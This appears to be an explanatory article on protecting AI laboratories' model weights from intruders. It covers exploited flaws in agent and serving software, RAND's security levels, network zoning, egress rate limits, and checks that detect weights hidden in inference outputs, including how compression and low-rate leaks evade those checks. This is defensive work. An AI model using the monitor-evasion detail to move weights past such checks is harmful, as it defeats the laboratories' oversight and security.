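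Infosecurity Magazine reports that 782 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were in agent frameworks, programs that let a model use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Another 212 were in inference and serving software. Nearly a quarter of those 212 involved interfaces that required no login or servers that outsiders could use to reach internal systems. Google warns that such flaws can let attackers get past a firewall, use up accelerator time or copy saved versions of a model.

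Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* lists 2,130 AI-related flaws for 2025, nearly four times Google's count for that year. Trend Micro probably uses a broader definition, since its categories include traditional machine-learning and GPU software. Its yearly figures also depend on how much people search for flaws. The number rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, largely because of an audit of one program, Google's TensorFlow. Some of the increase in 2026 probably also comes from more people searching with better tools.

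Attackers have used only a handful of the flaws in Google's count, as far as anyone has confirmed. Help Net Security names three:

- **CVE-2026-42271** is in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models from different providers. It let attackers take over the machine and steal the keys for those providers.
- **CVE-2025-3248** is in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, and let attackers run code from a distance.
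- **CVE-2026-5027**, also in Langflow, let them write files to the machine.

A handful of exploited flaws is about what one would expect. At the general rate for 2026, one flaw in 431, attackers would have exploited three or four of the 1,500 AI software flaws disclosed that year. These numbers are too small to show whether attackers find AI software more or less attractive than other software.

### Why Google had seen no zero-day attacks

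Google also said in September 2026 that it had not yet seen anyone exploit a zero-day in AI infrastructure. This is unlikely to be chance. Across all software, Google found that roughly 69% of the flaws attackers exploited over the 20 months were zero-days. If the same rate applied to AI infrastructure, there would be only about a 3% chance that none of the three named AI flaws was a zero-day.

One explanation is that attackers had easier ways in. Someone who finds a Ray cluster open to the internet has no reason to use a zero-day on it. Stolen keys make access even easier. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes criminals who used other people's AI accounts and ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that another group stole cloud keys in March 2026 through poisoned copies of the LiteLLM package.

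Rediff's article also describes an automated attack system that Google found on an exposed server. Its operator had several advanced AI models available but still designed the system to work from published software updates, building exploits for the flaws those updates repaired.

Such attacks may also have gone undetected. An intruder who wants model weights has good reason to stay hidden, and ordinary security tools don't monitor management controllers for compromise. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that he thought large-scale hidden use of AI-discovered zero-days was less likely than AI models not yet being good enough to find important new ones, because so many researchers are using AI to search for them. His argument offers little reassurance about AI clusters, because he was talking about software in general and researchers who find a flaw don't usually learn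 whether someone has already used it.

Google's count also depends on its definitions. It covers software made for AI, but a laboratory also relies on Linux, management controllers and network equipment. If a spy reached a laboratory's model weights through a zero-day in a firewall, Google would presumably count that as an attack on network equipment. Edge and security appliances made up 14% of the exploited flaws in 2026. Ray is harder to classify because people disagree about whether its open interface is a flaw. Attackers began using the interface before the public reports of November 2023 and long before Ray offered a login, so if it is a flaw, those early attacks were zero-day exploitation. Google's count excludes them because it starts in 2025, when the problem was already well known.

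The explanation that attackers have easier ways in is better supported, because there are documented cases of attackers using them. But if a laboratory has closed those routes, an attacker who still wants its model weights would have a reason to use a zero-day.

### What sets AI systems apart

AI software is young and changes quickly. Google's figures show a rapid rise in reported flaws, and notes in the copied files are direct evidence that developers passed a mistake from project to project. Oligo blames the copying on pressure for speed and performance, which is plausible but has not been demonstrated. One advantage of newer software is that its flaws have had less time to remain secret; a flaw in a program from 2023 cannot have been secret for ten years. Of the flaws described here, the one with the longest documented life was in Linux, which was not made for AI.

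Customers and teams often share accelerators because the chips are expensive to leave idle. Wiz demonstrated that a 2025 flaw in the container toolkit could break the separation between customers, though there is no public record of an attacker using it this way. Universities have let many users run programs on the same computers for decades. It is more unusual for so many services to rely on one company's toolkit, as AI services do, and a mistake in that toolkit can affect a very large number of them at once.

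The claim that AI systems attract intruders because of their large, valuable files is based mostly on argument. Stolen weights would save a thief the cost of training. But the confirmed attacks on LiteLLM and Langflow gave intruders control of machines or access to keys, and the best-documented motive for the Ray attacks is free computing power. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, argues that states will attack controllers in AI data centres because training runs cost millions of dollars and take weeks, but it names no such attack.

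Direct evidence that long jobs make updates harder comes from scientific computing centres rather than AI companies. In June 2026 the Ohio Supercomputer Center repaired another Linux kernel flaw by restarting its machines in stages, without interrupting running jobs. After six days, 29 machines had still not been restarted, according to the center's *Rolling Reboot for Security Fix* (2026). By contrast, Italy's CINECA responded to a critical flaw by stopping work on all its clusters and ending the running jobs, according to its notice to users, *Temporary suspension of access and production due to a security vulnerability*.

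Jobs at such centres typically last hours or days, far less than a 60-day training run. AI laboratories seldom publish their maintenance records, so any estimate of how often they postpone a fix until a run ends is a guess.

Operators also have a reason to be cautious about updates, because an update can stop the work. A Japanese university's supercomputer received a new GPU driver during its summer maintenance in 2026, and accelerators on several machines then began to fail with errors. On 7 September the operators had to interrupt running jobs to restore the old driver, according to Institute of Science Tokyo's *Emergency Maintainance of Compute Nodes (2026-09-07, Completed)* (2026).

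## Designing systems on the assumption that one part is already compromised

"Assume breach" is the design rule that any component may already be compromised, so no single failure should expose the whole system. Engineers who follow it ask what an intruder would gain from one compromised part. Asking whether an attacker with an unreported flaw could get into a given machine doesn't help them decide what to build, because the answer is nearly always "possibly".

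Defenders don't need to know of a specific flaw to work out what an intruder could reach. For a package server, they assume an intruder controls it completely, then list the credentials it stores, the machines that accept its connections, and what those machines do with the files it sends. If the server stores a password that also opens the model store, a forgotten permission check on the server exposes the model weights. Deleting the password closes that route. The intruder could still replace a library that training jobs will run, so defenders also have to check where each library came from.

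Such a list is easy to get wrong. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and reviewed real attacks. Experts warned that even well-defended organisations may give a few people, such as operations or legal staff, emergency access to every encryption key. An extra copy of the weights on a forgotten server creates a similar risk, because an intruder who finds it can bypass the defences around the main copy.

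### Limiting what each part can do

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. A training job has to read its dataset and save its own model, but it does not need to read other models. Most researchers need to run a model but not copy it, so RAND recommends software that accepts inputs and returns results without handing over the weights. This software must not return individual weights on request, because a program could then collect them all. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, as a defence against organised criminals and insiders.

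In a zero-trust architecture, which NIST described in a 2020 guide, the system checks every request, including those from inside the network. An enforcement point intercepts each request, and a decision service determines whether this user, on this device, may use this resource. Permission lasts for one session, and a request isn't trusted just because it comes from an internal network address. Ray's original open interface, by contrast, accepted jobs from any machine that could connect to it. The weak point of zero trust is the decision service, since whoever controls it can approve any request. RAND notes that the attackers in the SolarWinds breach forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud and used them to reach victims' resources there.

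Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen one works. If an intruder copies a 90-day token and administrators remove the intruder the next day, the token may work for nearly three more months unless someone cancels it. A one-hour token would already have expired. Short lifetimes don't help while the intruder is still on the machine and can copy each new token. They also make the cluster depend on the service that issues tokens, because a 60-day training run would need about 1,440 one-hour tokens in a row.

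Two-person approval prevents anyone from copying the weights alone. Suppose 20 people can approve a copy, and an intruder has a 1% chance per year of taking over each person's account. If one approval is enough, the chance that the intruder can copy the weights is 18%. If two are required, the chance drops to 1.7%. RAND's higher security levels also call for a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that guards the weights. An attacker who controls two employees' computers then can't propose and approve a change overnight.

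The 1.7% figure holds only if the accounts are compromised independently. A flaw in the approval software, or in the laptops that all 20 people use, could remove most of the benefit.

### Weights that the host cannot read

An intruder who exploits a kernel flaw like Copy Fail can normally read the weights from the memory of a machine running the model, even if the stored copy is encrypted. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware that the machine's operating system cannot read.

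The accelerator first measures its firmware and signs the result with a key built into the chip. A separate key service checks the signature and the measurements, and releases the decryption key only if both are correct. The accelerator then decrypts the weights internally and encrypts anything that passes back through the host. An intruder who fully controls the host's operating system would see only encrypted data.

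Current chips don't fully achieve this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose the accelerator too. Commercial designs also aren't designed to stop attackers who can physically tamper with the hardware.

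Encryption also can't help if the flaw is in the program that legitimately uses the weights. An inference server has to run inside the protected area, and an intruder who takes it over can read whatever it reads. RAND therefore wants the protected area to run only audited, signed code that can output nothing except the model's response. The experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although in 2024 the technology for accelerators was not ready for production.

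### When three barriers share a flaw

Suppose an intruder has to get through three barriers to reach the model weights, and each barrier has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If there is also a 2% chance that someone finds one flaw that defeats all three, perhaps because they run on the same kernel, the total rises to about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high.

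In general, with n barriers that each fail with probability p, and a shared flaw with probability s:

chance that all fail = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − pⁿ)

| Design | Chance that all barriers fail in a year |
|---|---|
| Three barriers, no shared flaw | 0.1% |
| Three barriers, 2% chance of a shared flaw | 2.1% |
| Six barriers, 2% chance of a shared flaw | 2.0% |
| Two barriers, no shared flaw | 1.0% |

Doubling the number of barriers from three to six hardly helps, because the same flaw defeats them all. Two barriers with nothing in common are safer than six that share a component. The 2% chance of a shared flaw is an invented figure, and nobody knows the true one for a real cluster. But even a 0.1% chance would double the risk for three barriers.

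Barriers can also fail together because the attacker is unusually capable. Suppose that in half the years the laboratory faces criminals who have a 1% chance of getting through each barrier, and in the other half it faces a state agency with a 19% chance. The average chance per barrier is still 10%, but the chance that all three fail in a given year rises from 0.1% to 0.34%, nearly all of it from the years with the state agency.

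Flaws shared by many computers once let a single program disrupt much of the internet. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls SQL Slammer, a self-copying program that scanned over 90% of the internet within ten minutes of its release in 2003. Experts he quotes from that year wrote that such programs spread so fast because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. The investment bank where Healey worked disconnected from the internet for a week to install the fix.

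### What variety costs

Thiergart and colleagues use two encryption devices from different suppliers where two secure sites exchange data. Traffic must pass through both in turn, so a flaw in one product leaves the other working. But staff must learn, monitor and update both products, and a breakdown in either stops the traffic. If each device is out of service 1% of the time, the link is down about 2% of the time.

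Using different software products reduces the risk of theft only if an attacker has to defeat all of them. Suppose a laboratory keeps copies of its model weights on two sets of servers with different operating systems, and each system has an independent 10% chance of being breached in a year. An intruder needs only one copy, so the chance of theft rises from 10% with one system to 19% with two. The second system protects the laboratory from losing all its servers at once, but that protection may matter more to a hospital than to a laboratory guarding a secret.

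Products from different developers may also share parts, like the AMI controller firmware in servers from both HPE and Lenovo, or the code that SGLang's developers took from vLLM. To find out whether two barriers are really different, a laboratory has to list what each depends on, including its firmware, encryption library and login service.

Full variety is too expensive for a whole cluster, since few laboratories could run their training software on two unrelated kinds of accelerator. Variety makes most sense at the few points where a single failure would expose the weights, such as the key service and the connection between sites.

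### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels (SL) for model weights, each according to the attacker that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Zero-days expected | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | No | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Occasional | 2 |
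| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Many | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Many | 8 |

RAND calls layers independent if each should hold even after all the others have failed completely. Testers examine each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the test. RAND calls for more layers against attackers with more zero-days. For illustration, an attacker with a 70% chance of getting through any one layer would get through two independent layers 49% of the time, four layers 24% of the time and eight layers 6% of the time. RAND does not use a formula to set the number of layers.

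Even the lower levels are demanding for an AI cluster. SL2 requires security updates to be installed on production systems within 21 days, and SL3 requires critical ones within seven. If training machines count as production systems, a laboratory that updates them only between 60-day runs would miss even the SL2 deadline.

At SL4, the laboratory stores weights on isolated machines and uses confidential computing where it is available. Connections to those machines pass through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. The security team needs about 100 people, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience with state-level attacks. At SL5, the weights are either on a network with no outside connection or inside tamperproof devices that can run a model but cannot output its weights. Nobody works with the system alone. A lost key to the weights cannot be recovered, because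 a recovery procedure would give attackers another way in.

RAND describes these lists as rough benchmarks, not a standard that an inspector could certify. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some believed SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

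### Work on the highest level since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It published the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026. It plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

The draft would put the weights in enclaves inside an already isolated network. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run programs there interactively. Researchers can experiment more freely in the rest of the isolated network. The draft mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. The acknowledgments list security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI among the contributors, but that doesn't commit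 either company to following the draft.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic than its 2024 study. It proposes SL5 facilities that RAND believes operators can build today with proven technologies. Narrower scope probably explains part of the difference, since these centres are purpose-built to run trained models for national security and emergency response and do not have to accommodate training runs or hundreds of researchers. Proven components are weaker evidence than a finished facility that has withstood testing.

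Money may be as much of an obstacle as technology. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies will spend too little on protection because each extra layer costs them much more than the last, while society gets most of the benefit. It also concludes that only governments can provide some of what SL5 needs, such as counterintelligence. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

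Other groups are writing standards for more ordinary facilities. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) included a talk on a RAND standard for SL3. The law firm Wiley reports in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST has also issued a first draft of its own recommendations for AI data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to research ideas. Encrypting the weights does not protect these ideas, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation.

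Laboratories reveal little about the security level they have reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few had started on SL4, but stressed that none of this was public. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had implemented its own ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop most non-state attackers. ASL-3 sounds similar to SL3, but the requirements differ, and a company's announcement is not an independent audit. On either account, the leading laboratories were not yet ready for an attacker with many zero-days.

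### Detecting an intruder without knowing the flaw

Many security tools compare activity with patterns from earlier attacks. Defenders have no such pattern for an unreported flaw, but they can still watch for what an intruder does after getting in. For example, they should investigate immediately if the package server logs in to the model store, which it doesn't need to do, or if a token issued to a training job appears on an office laptop, whatever flaw made it possible.

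The number of false alarms makes intrusions hard to detect. Suppose a cluster records ten million uses of credentials a day, and a detector wrongly flags one in 100,000. Staff would have to examine 100 false alarms a day, or about 3,000 a month, to find one real intrusion. Restricting what each machine may do makes intrusions easier to detect, because any departure from a short list of permitted actions stands out. At SL4, RAND wants staff to be able to match every communication with the weight store to a known, well-understood use. It accepts that this may not be feasible across a whole organisation.

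The volume of data in an AI cluster makes monitoring harder still. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring techniques used in ordinary offices may not work at that volume. A decoy avoids much of the problem. The laboratory can place a fake copy of the weights on a server that nobody uses and set an alert for any attempt to open the copy. RAND includes decoys from SL3 upwards but notes that many experts consider them ineffective. An intruder may never find the fake copy, or may recognise that it is fake.

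Intruders also try to erase the evidence. RAND recommends sending logs from the most sensitive systems over a one-way hardware link to a separate network, where someone who controls the original machine can't edit them.

Published figures for how long intruders go unnoticed mostly describe attackers who were easy to find. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reported a median of 11 days for the break-ins it investigated in 2024. The median was five days when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand, and 26 days when an outsider warned the victim. A spy who wants model weights has no reason to send a ransom demand, so the 26-day figure is more relevant to an AI laboratory, though it too excludes intrusions that nobody has discovered.

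RAND states that most advanced attackers persist for years before discovery, but it cites Ablon and Bogart, who measured how long flaws stay secret, not how long intruders stay inside a network. RAND's interviews with national security experts support the claim better. Many of those experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Look first or patch first?

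Citrix's NetScaler, like F5's BIG-IP, handles traffic between the internet and an organisation's internal servers. On 27 September 2026, Citrix released fixes for eight flaws. Attackers were already exploiting two of them, one of which gave them full control of the device without a password. The attacks had been going on all month, according to the researcher Kevin Beaumont in Help Net Security's *Citrix NetScaler RCE zero-days exploited globally for weeks (CVE-2026-88771, CVE-2026-88772)* (2026).

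Installing the fix keeps new attackers out but may leave an earlier intruder's hidden access in place, as Jones (2026), in *Citrix NetScaler exploitation began days before public notification*, warns. Experts disagreed on what to do first:

- **Citrix** told customers to install the update, then look for signs of a break-in.
- **Charles Carmakal**, Mandiant's chief technology officer, told them to look first. He wrote that "patching alone may not eradicate the threat actor from your environment", as Infosecurity Magazine reported.
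- **CISA** also advised looking first where possible and preserving evidence, because an update can destroy what investigators need, according to ITmedia's *「パッチを当てても安心できない」 Citrix NetScalerゼロデイ、CISAが異例の対応を要求* (2026). But it gave federal agencies only until 30 September to install the fix, according to TechRadar's *Citrix says two worrying NetScaler RCE zero-days exploited in attacks*.

The break-ins were hard to detect. Citrix supplied a detection script but acknowledged that it could miss some of them. The script relied on logs that many devices had probably overwritten since the first attacks, and the intruders had deleted traces. Beaumont was tracking more than 100 victims and found that the hidden access program was different on each one, so defenders could not use a pattern from one victim to find the program on another.

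Waiting was also dangerous. Help Net Security's *NetScaler zero-day exploitation escalates into mass attacks (CVE-2026-88771)* (2026) reports that attempts against NetScaler devices started within minutes of a demonstration exploit being released. By 29 September, Beaumont estimated that fewer than 10% of exposed devices had the fix. An attacker could have broken into a clean device while its owner spent two days examining it.

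A laboratory can avoid most of this conflict by disconnecting the device, copying its disk and memory, and investigating the copy. Meanwhile, it can build a replacement from a trusted image that includes the fix. Copying is quick for the many NetScaler installations that run as virtual machines, though customers lose service until the replacement is ready. Some suppliers advised customers to shut down their devices before Citrix released the fix. Shutting down stops an attack at once but erases any evidence held only in memory.

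### Rebuilding after a break-in

An administrator who deletes the malicious files they find can't be sure they found them all. It is safer to erase the machine and rebuild it from a copy that the intruder could not have changed. RAND recommends keeping a read-only "gold image" of all software that protects the weights and regularly comparing the running software with it. The comparison can reveal an intruder's changes, and staff can use the image to restore a clean version. They have to check or replace the management controller's firmware separately.

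A package server rebuilt from a clean image may still contain the flaw that let the intruder in. If nobody has identified the flaw, the server is as vulnerable as it was before. The laboratory can limit who may connect to the server until a fix exists, but it can't rule out a second break-in.

After removing the intruder, administrators should replace every credential that the compromised machine stored or handled. An intruder who still has access can copy the new ones. Using short-lived tokens leaves fewer credentials to replace, but replacing long-lived secrets, such as the MUNGE key on a Slurm cluster, requires planned downtime.

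To check that nobody has changed the weights, the laboratory compares their cryptographic hash with one it recorded earlier. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. The recorded hashes need to be on a separate system, or an intruder could replace them too. A match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the laboratory recorded the hash. If an intruder altered the training data or code before then, the resulting model would still pass the check.

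The safest option in that case is to resume training from a copy saved before the intruder arrived, so it is valuable to know the date of entry. The cluster of 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each costs $480,000 a day. If staff discover an intruder on day 50 of a run and reliable logs show that the intruder arrived on day 40, repeating ten days costs $4.8 million. If the logs are gone and the intruder might have been there from the start, repeating all 50 days costs $24 million.

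## Dividing the network and limiting what can leave it

An intruder who has taken over the package server can attack only the machines that server can connect to. On a flat network, where any machine may connect to any other, those machines include the model store and every management controller. Network segmentation divides the network into zones and permits only listed connections between them. The intruder then needs a stolen credential, or another flaw in a service reachable through a listed connection, to get further.

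Segmentation can also limit egress, the traffic leaving a zone or site. Someone who reaches the model weights still has to send them out, and a large model's weights take a long time to send over a slow link.

### A plan with six zones

A simple plan for a laboratory has these zones:

- **Management controllers:** the small second computers on every server's main board.
- **Training cluster:** the accelerators, the scheduler, and the high-speed network, or fabric, that links the accelerators.
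- **Weight storage:** finished models and the copies saved during training.
- **Build systems:** the machines that turn source code into packages and container images, including the package server.
- **Staff machines:** laptops and desktops.
- **Public serving:** the inference servers and gateways that answer customers.

The six zones form 15 pairs, and the table lists a suggested starting point for each. Direction matters because a firewall can let a training job open a connection to the model store while blocking any connection opened from the store to the cluster.

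| Pair of zones | Connections to allow | Connections to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers and training cluster | None | All |
| Controllers and weight storage | None | All |
| Controllers and build systems | None; administrators bring firmware in through their gateway | All |
| Controllers and staff machines | A few administrators, through one guarded gateway | All other staff, and anything a controller opens |
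| Controllers and public serving | None | All |
| Training cluster and weight storage | Jobs read and save their own models | Access to other models, and anything the store opens |
| Training cluster and build systems | Jobs download approved packages and images | Uploads, and logins from build machines |
| Training cluster and staff machines | Staff submit jobs and read results | Direct logins, and copying of weights |
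| Training cluster and public serving | None; finished models pass through storage | All |
| Weight storage and build systems | Storage servers download signed updates | Any reading of weights |
| Weight storage and staff machines | None | All |
| Weight storage and public serving | Inference servers read released models | Writing, and access to unreleased models |
| Build systems and staff machines | Staff submit code for review and download packages | Direct changes to finished packages |
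| Build systems and public serving | Inference servers download approved images | Uploads |
| Staff machines and public serving | Operators release new versions and read health data | Routine logins, and anything a server opens |

Six of the pairs need no connection. Only three zones need an internet connection: build systems to download software, staff machines for ordinary office work, and public serving to reach customers.

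An intruder could still reach the weights, for example through a malicious library that passes review and runs inside a training job. But the cluster has no internet link, so the intruder must also move the data out through another zone, which takes more steps and gives defenders more chances to notice.

The zones also need rules for traffic inside them. Management controllers do not need to communicate with one another, and blocking that traffic would stop an attacker from using one controller to send commands to the rest, which Eclypsium warned could happen with the MegaRAC flaw.

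The fabric is harder to divide. Accelerators often exchange data through it without involving the operating system, so the traffic may bypass firewall software on the servers. A link of 400 Gbit/s, a common speed, carries a terabyte in 20 seconds, and few firewalls could inspect that without slowing the training run. The fabric's switches can separate groups of machines, but it is safer to assume that an intruder on one machine can reach everything on the same fabric. On that assumption, the laboratory can keep untrusted jobs off the fabric and connect it to nothing else.

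### Five ways to separate zones

A firewall compares each attempted connection with a list of rules and blocks whatever the list doesn't allow. The laboratory has to buy enough firewall capacity for all the traffic between the zones and employ people who understand the rules. A flaw in the firewall can open every boundary it enforces, and attackers often use zero-days in security and networking products. Firewalls also let through attacks on permitted services. For example, rules that allow training jobs to use the package server normally also allow a request that exploits a flaw in the server's permission check.

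Virtual networks cost less because they need no extra cables. Switches label traffic with a network number and deliver it only to machines on the same virtual network, and cloud companies do much the same in software. But these networks share their switches, so a flaw in the switch firmware, a stolen administrator password, or a typing mistake in the configuration can join them.

Rules on each workload are more precise, and can let one program on a server reach the model store while refusing every other program on that server. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) notes that this approach usually requires extra software on every machine, which staff must maintain and which may not work on appliances or old equipment. It may not work on management controllers either. An intruder who uses a kernel flaw like Copy Fail to take control of a machine's operating system can also switch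 off the rules on that machine, though the rules on the machine at the other end of a connection still apply.

A one-way link has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so no software flaw can make data flow backwards. The sender gets no confirmation that anything arrived, which rules out ordinary logins and most standard network protocols unless special software at each end imitates the missing replies. A link into weight storage can bring in updates without letting weights out, but an update can carry an attack on the program that reads it. RAND recommends using one-way links to send logs outwards, but an attacker can also use such a link to send out stolen data.

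Physical disconnection means having no cable or wireless link. It adds the most daily work, because people must carry every update and result by hand, and it lengthens the patch gap. The files they carry can still bring in an attack. The Stuxnet malware reached Iranian uranium centrifuges on a disconnected network by spreading on USB drives and exploiting Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. Systems that serve the public cannot use this method, since customers have to connect to them.

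The cost of physical separation depends heavily on how much traffic a system carries. Management controllers send very little, so they can use separate, inexpensive switches, which keeps a flaw in the main switches from exposing them. Weight storage needs fast links to the training cluster, so it can't be physically disconnected unless the cluster is too.

### Allow-lists for outgoing traffic

Many networks block unwanted incoming connections but let machines inside connect to almost anything. An egress allow-list limits each zone to the outside destinations its work requires. For example, the build systems might need to reach a dozen software registries, while the training cluster needs none.

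If an allow-list includes a site where anyone can create an account and upload files, an attacker can send stolen data there, even if the laboratory needs the site only for downloads. A proxy, a server that makes outside requests on behalf of other machines, can allow downloads from the site and block uploads. To do this, it has to inspect the requests, which makes it a more complicated and more valuable target. Even a download request contains some text from the sender, so the proxy reduces how much data can leak but doesn't prevent leaks entirely.

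### Limiting the rate at which data can leave

The weights of a large model are much bigger than most data worth stealing, so a limit on outgoing bandwidth can protect them even when an intruder controls the machines that hold them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits of this kind that the company has put on the secure environments that hold its weights. The company called the limits preliminary and, unlike most of its other new measures, experimental. It aims to make the rate low enough that copying the weights before anyone notices becomes very difficult.

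Setting the limits also had an immediate benefit, because Anthropic first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It has not published the rates, so outsiders can't calculate how much time the limits would give its security team.

The basic calculation is simple:

time to copy = size of the weights in bits / outgoing rate in bits per second

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s and about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s.

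These times are much shorter if the attacker can compress the file first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that attackers could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. Their ratios assume an original size of two bytes per parameter, so for this model they apply to 2 TB, not 1 TB.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
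|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model, one byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| The same model, compressed 16 times | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| The same model, compressed 100 times | 20 GB | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 44 hours |
| 100-billion-parameter model, one byte each | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 9 days |

The 16-fold figure comes from a test on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, but the 100-fold figure is an extrapolation. A laboratory choosing a limit would still be wise to assume the file an attacker would send out is far smaller than the one on its disks.

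Slowing a theft helps only if someone is watching for it. Brown and colleagues assume a constant chance p of detection each day, so a theft lasting T days stays undetected with probability (1 − p)^T. With a 5% daily chance of detection and a transfer limit of 1 Mbit/s, the thief has less than a 1% chance of copying the full 1 TB unnoticed. Compressing the file by a factor of 16 raises that chance to 55%, and a factor of 100 raises it to 91%.

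A limit on the total amount of data leaving a data centre can restrict theft even when nobody detects it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB ever leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network. But a working laboratory needs a new allowance every day, and even a steady 1 Mbit/s adds up to about 11 GB a day.

A site with several exits must limit their combined traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of a model. For a 1 TB model, that is 100 MB each, so a separate limit of 1 Mbit/s on every server would still let the whole model out within 14 minutes. Equipment at the edge of the zone has to enforce the limit, because an intruder could remove one set on the server itself.

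No practical limit protects small secrets. A password or an encryption key leaves in a fraction of a second at any of these rates.

### Serving zones need a wide exit

A training cluster can work with almost no outgoing traffic, but a public service has to send data out. Plain text needs little bandwidth, since 1 Mbit/s carries about 20,000 English words a second. Images, audio and video need far more. Rinberg and colleagues write that inference providers often have to allow hundreds of gigabytes a day into and out of their data centres.

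An intruder on an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to customers. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the answers as they leave. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a number called a seed determines the random part. A separate, trusted machine can use the same seed to work out which token the model should have chosen. Hiding data changes some of the choices, which creates mismatches. Small numerical differences between machines also cause some mismatches, and a careful intruder can hide a little data among them.

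On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check reduced the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. But if the thief first compresses the model to 125 GB, it would take only about 25 days. The check also fails if the intruder controls the machine that performs it, so Rinberg and colleagues put it on separate hardware with separate software.

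A later method lets operators test for leaks after every response while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a fixed level. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that, in trials on four models, the method missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token over 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 1 TB would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, perhaps a dozen long answers. The serving zone should therefore hold as few keys as possible, and none that give access to anything valuable elsewhere.

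Compressing the answers would let operators set tighter limits on outgoing data without cutting off customers, because text generally compresses better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a strict limit and having it send only very short answers to a weaker model outside, which would write the full text. This is still a research proposal, and it would be of little use to a service that produces video.

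### A shared service is part of the boundary

If a firewall blocks training jobs from the internet but lets them use a package server that downloads libraries from it, there is still an indirect route out. An intruder who takes over the server from the training side can use every connection the server has. The server is therefore as much a part of the boundary as the firewall, although its makers designed it to distribute software, not to contain intruders.

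Suppose the firewall has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and the package server has a 10% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them opens the boundary is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or about 11%. A better firewall can't bring this below 10%. Other shared services add to the risk, because machines in different zones often use the same servers for logins, logs, backups, monitoring, timekeeping and internet address lookups. Five such services, each with a 3% chance of failure, would by themselves create a 14% chance of opening the boundary, assuming that each has links on both sides that an intruder could use.

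The laboratory can fix this by listing every service that machines on both sides can reach, then removing each one, giving each side its own copy, or protecting it as carefully as the firewall. For the package server, it could run two machines. The outer one would download libraries from the internet and pass them inwards, and the inner one would serve them to training jobs and be unable to open outside connections. An intruder who took over the inner server would still have to get past the link to the outer one.

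In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy had opened a test environment to the outside. The proxy had been the environment's only permitted outside connection.

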